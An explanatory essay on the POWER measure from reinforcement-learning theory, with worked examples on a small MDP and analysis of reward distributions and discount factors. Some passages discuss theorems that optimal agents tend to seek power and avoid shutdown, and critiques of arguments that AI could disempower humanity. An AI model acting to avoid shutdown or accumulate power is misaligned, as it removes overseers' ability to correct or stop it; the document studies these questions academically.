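# POWER as normalized average optimal value, and how it depends on the discount factor

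## What POWER measures and the concepts it uses

POWER measures how well placed an agent is to pursue goals in general. It belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies agents that learn to collect reward. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, introduced it with several co-authors in a preprint of December 2019. The capitals distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. To calculate it, one picks a position in a model of the world, works out how well the best possible behaviour from there would do at each of a wide range of goals, averages the results, and makes two adjustments.

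Some positions are useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with two familiar examples: money is useful for many different goals, and a person under physical restraint can pursue few of them. Both observations make sense without specifying a goal. The standard tools of reinforcement learning can't express them directly because they evaluate a position only for a specified goal. POWER evaluates a position in a fixed environment while leaving the goal open.

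### States, policies and rewards

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every pair of state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Textbook MDPs usually include rewards, but Turner and colleagues remove them because rewards are what they want to vary. They call the result a rewardless MDP, and theirs has finitely many states and actions. One of their examples is Pac-Man without its usual score function. The ghosts and the permitted moves are unchanged, but no screen counts as better than any other.

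A much smaller MDP is enough for the definitions. It has four states: Start, A, B and Z. From Start the agent can go to A or to Z. At A it can stay or step to B. From B it can only go back to A, and at Z it can only stay. (A, B and Z behave like three of the states in the running example of Turner and colleagues, under plainer names.)

A is a self-loop state (the papers call it a 1-cycle), meaning that some action there keeps the agent in place with certainty. Z is a terminal state, which no action can leave, like the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. Every terminal state is also a self-loop state, but the difference between A and Z matters a good deal for POWER because an agent at A can also leave.

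A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state. In the small MDP only Start and A offer a choice, with two actions each, so there are four policies. "Go to A, then stay there" is one of them.

A reward function represents the agent's goal. It assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every time step it spends there, including the first. For example, one reward function that favours B assigns 0 to Start, 0.4 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.6 to Z.

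The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. (Turner's papers call it the discount rate.) At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along the agent's path. An agent that starts at A and stays there has a return of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + …, or 0.8. If it alternates between A and B instead, its return is 0.4 + 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1125 + …, or about 1.13.

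A policy's value at a state is its expected return from that state, which accounts for any chance in the transitions. The optimal value of a state is the largest value that any policy achieves from it. For the reward function that favours B, the optimal value of A at γ = 0.5 is about 1.13.

Optimal behaviour can change with γ even though the goal stays the same. From Start, at γ = 0.5, going to Z yields a discounted return of 0.6, while going to A and then alternating between A and B yields about 0.57, so Z is the better choice. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 5.4 and about 5.73, so A is better. The optimal choice changes at γ = 2/3. B is the best state in this MDP, but it is two steps from Start and the agent can occupy it only every other step, so going to A is better only when the agent gives enough weight to future reward.

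### Visit distributions

There is a more useful way to write these sums. Instead of following the rewards along the path, one can count how much time the policy spends in each state, with later time discounted, and bring in the rewards afterwards. The vector of discounted expected visits is the visit distribution of policy π from state s:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

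Here $s_t$ is the state at time t, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is the vector with a 1 in that state's entry and 0 everywhere else. Under the alternating policy, an agent that starts at A is there at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, so A's entry is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²). The agent reaches B one step after each visit to A, so B's entry is γ times A's, or γ/(1−γ²). At γ = 0.5 the two entries are 4/3 and 2/3.

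Value is now a dot product. The expected reward at time t is the expected indicator vector times the vector **r** that lists the reward of each state, so

$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t)\right]=\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

For the alternating policy this gives 4/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.9 ≈ 1.13, the same figure as before.

The entries of a visit distribution always sum to 1/(1−γ). The agent is in exactly one state at each time step, so the entries of the expected indicator vector sum to 1, even when transitions are random and the entries are probabilities. Step t therefore contributes γ^t in total, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). In the example, 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 = 1/(1−0.5). The word "distribution" is a little loose, since the entries don't sum to 1. The total discounted time is the same for every policy and starting state, so policies differ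 only in how they divide it among states.

The dot product separates the visit distribution, which depends on the environment and the policy, from **r**, which represents the goal. Ordinary value calculations mix the two. With them separated, one can list all the visit distributions available from a state before choosing a goal, and Turner and colleagues treat that list as a formal account of the agent's options there. Z's list has one entry, in which the agent spends all its time at Z, while A's has two, one for staying and one for alternating. The optimal value of a state is the largest dot product of **r** with any entry on its list.

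Having more options doesn't always put the agent in a better position, though. Suppose B had a self-loop too. From A, the agent could then stay at A, move to B and stay there, or alternate between them. But alternating would never be the only best choice. If A's reward is at least as high as B's, staying at A does as well or better, and if B's is higher, the agent should go to B and stay there. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated. It adds nothing to the optimal value, whatever the goal. In the original MDP, where B has no self-loop, alternating is not dominated, because it is the only way to collect B's reward.

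### From power to an average over goals

Turner and colleagues connect optimal values to power through what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They cite Sattarov's *Power and technology* (2019), which surveys ideas about power and their bearing on technology. A critical notice of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Power and Technology*, describes his contrast between dispositional "power to" and episodic "power over". Literacy is the standard example of the dispositional kind, because a literate person has the power to read even when asleep. POWER is also dispositional, since a state has it whether or not the agent ever uses the options available from that state.

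According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sattarov is a pluralist who holds that the various analyses of power describe different sides of a complex phenomenon and aren't rivals. The dispositional view is therefore a respectable one, but Sattarov's book gives no reason to prefer it to the others. The reviewer also complains that the book does little beyond paraphrase other people's work, but this hardly matters here because Turner and colleagues only needed to cite an existing view. Sattarov's concept also fits POWER only loosely, because it concerns people's power to bring about morally or socially significant outcomes, whereas a reward function can favour any state for no reason.

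Turner also made a linguistic argument on the podcast AXRP, pointing out that the French *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power". This is suggestive, but a critic who cares mostly about power over other people could find phrases that support that view too.

Average optimal value formalizes the dispositional view of power. The optimal value of a state for a reward function R measures how well an agent in that state can achieve the goal R. Averaging this value over a probability distribution of reward functions measures the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. How to choose that distribution is a substantial question of its own.

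Computing POWER means finding the best policy for each reward function before averaging, and this order matters. To see why, suppose a second reward function gives 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and leaves Z at 0.6. Suppose also that the two reward functions are equally likely and that γ = 0.5.

| Position and behaviour | Goal that favours B | Goal that favours A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A, best policy for each goal | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
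| At A, always stay | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| At A, always alternate | 1.13 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| At Z | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

An agent that had to commit to a policy before knowing its goal would average 1.30 at A, whichever policy it chose. If it knows the goal first, it averages 1.47, so the choice at A is worth 0.17. A measure that averaged over goals before choosing the best policy would miss this gain. If all rewards had a mean of 1/2, for instance, any single policy would average 1/2 × 1/(1−γ) from any state, because the discount weights have the same sum from every state, and all states would score the same. States differ in POWER only because the agent can fit its behaviour to the goal.

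Each reward function in the average represents the single goal of a separate agent, or one possible goal of the same agent, and the agent pursues that goal perfectly. The "range of goals" is therefore not a list of things one agent wants at once.

### Waiting for a random task

The June 2020 version of the paper gave a second motivation, which doesn't depend on any theory of what "power" means. Suppose an agent has some free time before it is assigned a random task. If it is in state s when the task arrives and acts optimally from then on, its expected return is the average optimal value of s. It should therefore wait in the state with the highest average optimal value among those it can reach and stay in. In the small MDP, with the table's two goals as the possible tasks, that state is A, where the expected return is 1.47, compared with 1.20 at Z.

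This is arguably the firmer of the two motivations, since the average follows from a decision problem and does not depend on agreement about what "power" means. It assumes that the free time carries no penalty and that the agent knows the probabilities of the tasks. It supports only the average optimal value itself, and the adjustments that turn this into POWER have separate justifications.

A related idea appears in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which sets up a game between a human and an AI system that doesn't know its objective at first. The human communicates the objective later, and the system does best by maximizing its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

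### How the measure came about

Turner had been working on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to penalize it. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. In the early experiments those other goals were randomly generated reward functions, yet the agent would still, for example, take a slightly longer path to avoid pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal explanation at the time for why random goals should relate to side effects that people care about. He began working through small MDPs to find out, and came to think that the same mathematics was relevant to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

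The December 2019 preprint, with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, came out of that work. The authors then revised it heavily. The 2020 version covered deterministic environments, in which each action has one certain outcome, and IID rewards, which are drawn independently for each state from the same distribution. The later version allows stochastic environments and defines POWER for any bounded distribution over reward functions. The paper also forms the fourth chapter of the 2022 thesis. The authors wanted a measure of power partly to compare it with optimality probability, the chance that a given action is optimal for a randomly drawn goal.

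In its later form, for a reward distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the definition reads:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

In the formula, $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of s for the reward function R, and the expectation is the average over goals. With the two goals in the table and γ = 0.5, A has a POWER of about 0.82 and Z has a POWER of 0.6.

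## Choosing the goals to average over

POWER depends on two choices, the list of states and the reward distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The list has to be chosen first, because every goal gives the same reward to two situations that are listed as the same state. Either choice can change POWER greatly, even if the environment stays the same.

### Bounded and independent rewards

Turner and colleagues place only one condition on the distribution for POWER, which is that it must have bounded support. This means that every reward falls between two fixed numbers. The condition guarantees that the average exists. Suppose instead that each state's reward is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward, which is therefore infinite. Every state then has infinite POWER, and there is nothing left to compare. (Bounded support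 is slightly stricter than necessary. A normal distribution has no bounds, but the largest of finitely many normal draws still has a finite expected value.)

Within that condition, the distribution can take any form. For example, the rewards of two states can be positively correlated, or a single reward function can have all the probability. The simplest choice is IID rewards, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution X. No state is then more likely than another to have a high reward, so differences in POWER can come only from the transitions. X is usually the uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

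Turner and colleagues call the IID uniform case the maximum-entropy distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and IID uniform rewards have the highest entropy of any distribution over reward functions with values from 0 to 1. The usual argument for such a distribution is that it builds in the least information about the goal. That makes it a sensible default, but which distribution builds in the least information depends on how one describes goals. The square of a uniform reward also lies between 0 and 1 but isn't uniform, so someone who described goals by their squared rewards would get a different maximum-entropy distribution.

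### The best of n draws

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n self-loop states, and can reach no others. If the best of them has reward m, the agent goes there and stays. It receives m at every step after the first, so its optimal value minus the starting reward is γm + γ²m + …, or γm/(1−γ). Multiplying this by the factor (1−γ)/γ in the definition gives m. POWER is therefore the expected value of the largest of n rewards, whatever γ is.

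For uniform rewards this has a simple formula. Let M be the largest of n draws. M is at most x exactly when all n draws are at most x, and each draw independently has probability x of that, so the probability that M is at most x is xⁿ. The expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of its probability of exceeding x, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\int_0^1\left(1-x^n\right)dx=1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

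We can also get this without calculus by adding one more uniform draw. Its chance of falling below any given number m between 0 and 1 is m, so its chance of falling below M is the expected value of M. Each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the extra draw falls below M with probability n/(n+1), which is therefore the expected value of M.

| Number of draws | Expected largest, uniform rewards | Gain from the last draw | Expected largest, rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability |
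|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 7/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/90 | 511/512 |

The POWER of a terminal state depends on a single reward draw, so Z in the small MDP has a POWER of 1/2. If B had a self-loop, an agent at A could settle at either A or B, so A would have a POWER of 2/3.

The gains shrink quickly. A second option adds 1/6 and a ninth adds only 1/90, so POWER is a poor guide to how many options there are. The rewards in the right-hand column have the same mean as the uniform ones, but two options bring the average to 3/4. Even among IID distributions, how much an extra option adds depends on X, and it can add much more when X produces rare large rewards.

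Turner proves in his thesis that, under any IID distribution, a state's POWER is at least the mean of X and at most the expected maximum of several draws from X, one per state in the environment. For γ strictly between 0 and 1 and a continuous X, a state's POWER equals the lower bound only if the agent has a single visit distribution from that state. It equals the upper bound only if the agent can reach every state in one step and stay in any of them. In the small MDP, which has four states, the bounds under uniform rewards are 1/2 and 4/5. Z has a POWER of 1/2, and no state reaches 4/5 because the agent can never return to Start.

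### When the distribution decides the answer

Now suppose the distribution puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to Z and 0 to every other state. An agent at Z collects 1 at every step, so Z has a POWER of 1, the most that any state can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A and B have a POWER of 0 because the agent can't get from them to Z. Z therefore has more POWER than A and B, even though the agent has real choices at A and B and none at Z. Turner and colleagues point this out using the terminal state in their example.

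The calculation is correct, since Z is the best place for an agent that only wants to be at Z. But the "range of goals" now contains only one goal, so POWER is just a rescaled optimal value for that goal.

A less extreme distribution can also reverse the ranking. Turner shows that a state's POWER under a mixture of two reward distributions is the weighted average of its POWER under each. Suppose B has its self-loop again, and we put weight p on the distribution that always rewards Z and the rest on IID uniform rewards. Z then has a POWER of p + (1−p)/2, and A has (1−p) × 2/3. These are equal at p = 1/7, so Z has more POWER than A if we think the chance that the agent simply wants to be at Z is greater than one in seven.

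Small errors in the distribution have only small effects on POWER. Turner proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a state's POWER under two distributions can't differ by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. In the mixture above, moving from p = 0 to p = 1/7 produces a total variation distance of 1/7, and A's POWER falls by about 0.10. Turner also proves that if adjusting the rewards turns one distribution into the other, POWER changes by no more than the average size of the adjustment, summed over states.

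Optimality probability lacks the second kind of protection. In Turner's counterexample, the only reward is a tiny one at a state where the agent can stay. Moving that reward to another state is a tiny adjustment, but it lowers the probability that staying is optimal from 1 to 0.

These bounds help someone who already has a roughly correct distribution, but not someone choosing between IID uniform rewards and a distribution that strongly favours Z. For agents that nobody has built yet, it may be hard to know which of the two is closer to the truth.

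### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues respond by looking at many distributions at once. They take any distribution and permute it, which means changing which states receive which rewards while leaving everything else about it alone. The set of all distributions that one can make this way is the orbit of the original. The distribution that always rewards Z has four members in its orbit, one for each state. With the self-loop at B, they compare A and Z as follows:

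| State that always gets the reward | POWER of A | POWER of Z | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| A | 1 | 0 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | A |
| Z | 0 | 1 | Z |

A is ahead in two cases and Z in one. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the members of the orbit. They say that A has at least as much POWER as Z for "most" distributions if, for every bounded distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that one might start from,

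$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\mathrm{orbit}(\mathcal{D}):\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(A,\gamma)>\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(Z,\gamma)\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\mathrm{orbit}(\mathcal{D}):\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(A,\gamma)<\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(Z,\gamma)\}\right|$$

The vertical bars count the members of each set. Therefore, A has at least as much POWER as Z in at least half of every orbit.

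Why can't Z win the vote in some other orbit? Z's POWER is just the expected reward at Z, because the agent can only stay there. A's POWER is at least the expected reward at A, because the agent can stay there too. Suppose Z has more POWER under some distribution. The expected reward at Z must then be higher than the expected reward at A. Now swap the rewards of the two states. A's POWER becomes at least the old expected reward at Z, while Z's falls to the old expected reward at A, so A is ahead. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different distributions never turn into the same one. Every vote for Z therefore has its own matching vote for A. (The general theorem, which covers other states with more options at every γ, uses the same idea.)

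Under an IID distribution, every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution X, so permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged and the orbit has one member. A result that holds for "most" of the orbit must then hold for that member. A therefore has at least as much POWER as Z under every bounded IID distribution, uniform or not.

However, the comparison works for only two states at a time. Even if Z ranks below A for most members of an orbit, and A ranks below a third state for most members, all three may not rank in that order for most members. In an orbit with three members, each comparison could hold for two members while both hold for only one.

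A more serious limitation is that the vote gives each permutation equal weight, which is not how anyone chooses goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of an AI system usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find permutations that don't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. That could well be true, but counting permutations can't establish how difficult the designers' job is.

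The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point about using these theorems to argue that AI could disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

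In an MDP, any scruples about robbing a bank are already part of the reward function. The bank example is therefore better read as a case where the reward function is far from a random permutation than as a case of an optimal agent passing up something useful. Swapping the rewards for "rich after a robbery" and "honest and on a salary" gives another member of the same orbit, but there is no reason to think that members like that are as common among real people as the original. The objection counts against reading "most" as a forecast of what agents will want, but not against POWER as a measure of how useful a position is.

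One response is to count only the goals an agent could plausibly have learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions during training were optimal. They then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Swapping rewards among states the agent never visited in training leaves its training behaviour optimal, so the new reward function stays in the set.

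If a goal in the set makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting makes avoiding shutdown optimal, provided γ is high enough. With n such states, there are n swaps, and each produces a different goal that makes avoiding shutdown optimal. Therefore, at least n of every n+1 goals in the set make avoiding shutdown optimal.

This improves on counting all permutations, but it depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal at all, each goal in the set has to be equally likely, and rewards must be nonnegative. The agent also must not be able to return from the new state to any state it saw in training. This last assumption means that training places no limits on the rewards that matter after the new state, so the goals are effectively random again there.

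Their own example suggests that real learning is less random than this. An agent was trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. That was the wrong goal, but it recognizably extended what the agent had done in training. Randomly assigning rewards to unfamiliar states would rarely produce such orderly behavior.

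### What counts as a state

Permutations leave the list of states unchanged, and the list can matter as much as the distribution. Suppose an agent in a video game is about to lose, whatever it does. If the list contains one "game over" state, only one reward is drawn, and the agent's position has a POWER of 1/2 under IID uniform rewards. If the list contains nine distinguishable "game over" states and the agent can choose among them, the position's POWER is 9/10.

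Both of those conditions are necessary. If chance picked the ending, the agent's expected reward under each goal would be the average of the nine rewards, and POWER would still be 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the nine endings always had equal rewards. Dividing a state into several therefore leaves its POWER unchanged if the distribution gives the copies equal rewards. But that distribution isn't IID on the longer list of states, so "IID uniform" describes a different distribution over goals when the states are divided differently.

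A critic of the theorems took this worry further in an online discussion. He suggested that an apparent dead end could really be a million states that seem similar to us. Optimal agents would then tend to go there, and the results would depend on a subjective modelling decision. Turner replied that he used to think so too, but had changed his mind. An agent receives observations and produces actions. Its builders decide how to encode them, for example as Pac-Man screens and game controls, or as camera images and motor commands. The way the world works then determines the transitions. Saying that "game over" is really an enormous number of states is therefore a claim about the agent's encoding, and for ordinary Pac-Man the claim is false. It would also imply that reward functions could treat those states differently.

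Another participant objected that this only moves the subjective choice to an earlier stage, when somebody picks the architecture. He didn't think the consequences were too bad, though, because designers want few states for simplicity but enough for good performance, and he expected the encodings that balance the two to be mostly similar. Turner agreed that there needn't be one correct encoding. He argued that anyone trying to predict the behaviour of future agents should ask which encodings people will actually use and which goals are likely under each.

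The first critic raised a harder case, in which the state includes a record of every action the agent has taken. The record affects nothing else in the environment, but it prevents two different sequences of actions from leading to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the possible futures form a tree that branches the same way everywhere. All states then have equal POWER under IID rewards, even states in which the agent has lost all influence over the rest of the world. The critic thought that sufficiently complex environments might contain such a record without anyone adding it, since one could often work out the agent's past actions from the present state.

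Turner accepted the calculation and thought it gave the right answer for goals that can depend on the record in any way, because it is then easy to write a reward function that favours any given sequence of actions. Goals that ignore the record give the same results as before, but their rewards aren't IID over the new list of states. The critic still found it strange that an inert record could make instrumental convergence disappear, and preferred to give more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. Turner replied that the definition of POWER allows such a distribution, but he doubted that simplicity alone would exclude goals about the record.

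Turner seems to be right that an existing agent's encoding is a matter of fact, but the encoding determines only the list of states. IID rewards over that list may still be a poor description of the goals the agent might have, and the action-record example shows how much this can matter. A POWER value should therefore be reported with both the encoding and the reward distribution used to compute it.

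### Changing the units of reward

Even with the states and distribution settled, there is some freedom in how to write the rewards. Suppose one replaces every reward function R with aR + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number, and uses the same a and b throughout. Since total discounted time is always 1/(1−γ), every policy's value V becomes aV + b/(1−γ). The order of the policies doesn't change, and the same ones remain optimal. The new POWER is therefore

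$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[aV_R^{*}(s,\gamma)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-aR(s)-b\right]=a\cdot\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)+b$$

because b/(1−γ) − b is bγ/(1−γ), which the factor in front turns into b. Turner proves this rule in his thesis and shows that optimality probabilities stay the same.

For example, if rewards are uniform from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, then a = 2 and b = −1. A terminal state's POWER goes from 1/2 to 0. The POWER of a state with two places to settle goes from 2/3 to 1/3, and with nine places it goes from 9/10 to 4/5. The terminal state had three quarters as much POWER as the state with two places on the old scale, and has none on the new one. Such ratios aren't meaningful by themselves because they depend on the scale, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A POWER of 0 doesn't mean that the agent is powerless, and POWER can be negative.

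The order of the states is still the same on both scales, and so are the ratios between differences in POWER. For example, the difference between a state with one place to settle and a state with nine is 2.4 times the difference between a state with one place and a state with two.

All of this requires the same a and b for every reward function. Rescaling the goals separately can change which state has more POWER. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and one gives a reward of 1 only at A while the other gives a reward of 1 only at Z. A and Z each have a POWER of 1/2. If the second goal gives 2 instead, Z's POWER rises to 1 while A's stays at 1/2. An agent with either goal would behave exactly as before, so watching it can't reveal the right scale. Whoever chooses the distribution also has to decide how much a success at one goal counts relative to a success at another.

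## What POWER means at discount factor zero and near one

A POWER value depends on γ as well as on the states, the reward distribution and the units of reward. The dependence on γ is easiest to understand at the two ends of its range, where POWER is much simpler. At γ = 0, POWER is the expected reward of the best next step, and at γ = 1 it is the expected value of the best long-run average reward. Both results come from rewriting the definition in terms of the state the agent enters next.

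### Rewriting the definition

An optimal agent at s collects R(s) and then takes the action with the highest expected optimal value one step later, which γ discounts once:

$$V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V_R^{*}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

Here T(s,a) is the probability distribution of the next state s′ after action a. Subtracting R(s) leaves the second term, and the factor (1−γ)/γ cancels its γ, so

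$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V_R^{*}(s',\gamma)\right]\right]$$

This form shows what the two adjustments in the definition are for. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; title from the 2020 version) points out two problems with average optimal value: it includes the reward for the starting state, although the agent has no control over already being there, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition therefore subtracts the starting reward. The total discounted time from the next step onwards is 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ turns the total reward into an average.

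In that average, the next step has weight 1−γ, the step after it has weight (1−γ)γ, then (1−γ)γ², and so on, with the weights summing to 1. At γ = 0.1, the next step has 90% of the weight. At γ = 0.99, it has 1%, and the first 69 steps together have only about half. For any γ, POWER is the expected value of the best weighted average the agent can get.

The original formula divides by zero at γ = 0, and at γ = 1 it multiplies zero by a sum that may be infinite. POWER at these endpoints therefore means the limit as γ approaches each one. Turner and colleagues prove that both limits exist by bounding how fast POWER can change with γ.

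The proof starts with a single policy. The share of discounted time that the policy spends in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. This share can't exceed 1, so the ratio and its slope stay bounded even as γ approaches 1. Because there are finitely many policies and states, a single bound on the slope covers them all when rewards are bounded. Choosing the best policy for each goal and then averaging over goals can't make POWER change faster than this bound allows. The paper also shows that one can take the limit for each policy before choosing the best policy and averaging over goals, which makes POWER easy to calculate at the endpoints.

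### The best next step

At γ = 0, the optimal value of the next state is just its reward, because everything later has weight zero. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,0)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[R(s')\right]\right]$$

If the agent can move with certainty to any of n different states in one step, POWER at discount factor zero is the expected value of the largest of n rewards, which is n/(n+1) for IID uniform rewards on [0, 1]. Two actions that lead to the same state count once. The 2020 version of the paper gives this result for deterministic environments, and Turner extends it to random transitions in his thesis.

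At γ = 0, states beyond the immediate successors don't affect POWER. In the small MDP, the agent can go from Start to A or Z and from A to A or B, so Start and A each have a POWER of 2/3. B and Z have one successor each, so each has a POWER of 1/2. Their POWER is the same even though an agent at B will return to A, where it can choose again, and an agent at Z will never have another choice.

Chance reduces POWER because the agent can choose an action but not its outcome. Suppose the agent has two actions, and each is a fair lottery over its own two states, so that four different states could come next. Under IID uniform rewards, the value of each lottery is the average of two uniform rewards. The probability that such an average is at most x is 2x² when x is no more than 1/2, and 1 − 2(1−x)² when x is larger. Both lotteries are worth at most x with the square of that probability. As with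 the best of n draws, we integrate the probability that the better lottery is worth more than x:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,0)=1-\int_0^{1/2}4x^4\,dx-\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1-2(1-x)^2\right)^2dx=1-\frac{1}{40}-\frac{43}{120}=\frac{37}{60}$$

That is about 0.617, compared with 2/3 for two certain successors and 4/5 for four. The agent has less POWER than it would with two certain successors, even though it has more possible next states. An average of two rewards tends to be closer to 1/2 than a single reward is, so the better of two averages tends to be lower than the better of two single rewards.

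POWER also depends on which states the lotteries share. If both lotteries were over the same two states, the two actions would be interchangeable and POWER would be 1/2. If the agent could go to either of two states with certainty or toss a coin between them, POWER would be 2/3, the same as without the coin, because the expected reward of the toss always lies between the rewards of the two states.

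The γ = 0 formula is also a good approximation when γ is small. The steps after the next one have a total weight of γ, so POWER can't differ from its value at γ = 0 by more than γ times the range of the rewards. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.05, the formula is off by at most 0.05, however large the environment is.

### The best long-run average

When γ is near 1, POWER depends on how policies divide their time among states in the long run. Multiplying a policy's visit distribution by 1−γ makes its entries sum to 1, so each entry is the share of discounted time the policy spends in the corresponding state. The limit of these shares as γ approaches 1 is called a recurrent state distribution, or RSD.

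For example, suppose an agent starts at A and alternates between A and B. Its visit distribution is 1/(1−γ²) for A and γ/(1−γ²) for B. Multiplying by 1−γ gives 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), which both approach 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so this policy's RSD is half A and half B. If the agent always stays at A, A's share of the RSD is 1.

Now suppose the agent begins at Start, goes to A and then alternates between A and B. Start's share of the discounted time is 1−γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so the RSD is again half A and half B. The same happens to any reward the agent meets only on the way, because the first k steps together have a share of 1−γᵏ, which also approaches 0 for any fixed k. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the number of such steps is limited under every policy. The agent makes the same move whenever it is in the same state, so once it returns to a state,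 it repeats the same cycle forever. With 1,000 states, it takes at most 999 steps to reach that cycle.

If RSD(s) is the set of all RSDs available from s, and **d** is one of them, then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,1)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{d}\in \mathrm{RSD}(s)}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\right]$$

In a deterministic environment, each RSD belongs to a cycle in which the agent can end up, and **d**ᵀ**r** is the average reward of the states in that cycle. (A self-loop is a cycle with one state.) So we can calculate POWER at γ = 1 by listing the reachable cycles, averaging the rewards in each, and finding the expected value of the highest average.

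If the agent can't stay in one state of a cycle, the cycle is worth the average reward of its states, because the agent has to visit the bad states as well as the good ones. Suppose the agent can choose between two separate rings, each with two states that it must alternate between. With IID uniform rewards, each ring is worth the average of two uniform rewards, and the expected value of the better ring is 37/60, as we calculated earlier for two such averages. Two terminal states in place of the rings would give 2/3, so being forced to keep moving lowers POWER at γ = 1 by exactly as much as having to enter a lottery did at γ = 0.

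POWER is lower when the rings are longer. If each ring has 100 states, POWER is only about 0.516, because the average of 100 independent rewards is almost always close to 1/2, so the agent gains little by choosing between the rings. If the agent could instead stop at any state, it would have 200 to choose from, and POWER would be 200/201.

The values for the small MDP, with IID uniform rewards, are as follows.

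| State | POWER at γ = 0 | RSDs available | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2/3 | All Z; all A; half A and half B | 67/96 ≈ 0.70 |
| A | 2/3 | All A; half A and half B | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |
| B | 1/2 | All A; half A and half B | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |
| Z | 1/2 | All Z | 1/2 |

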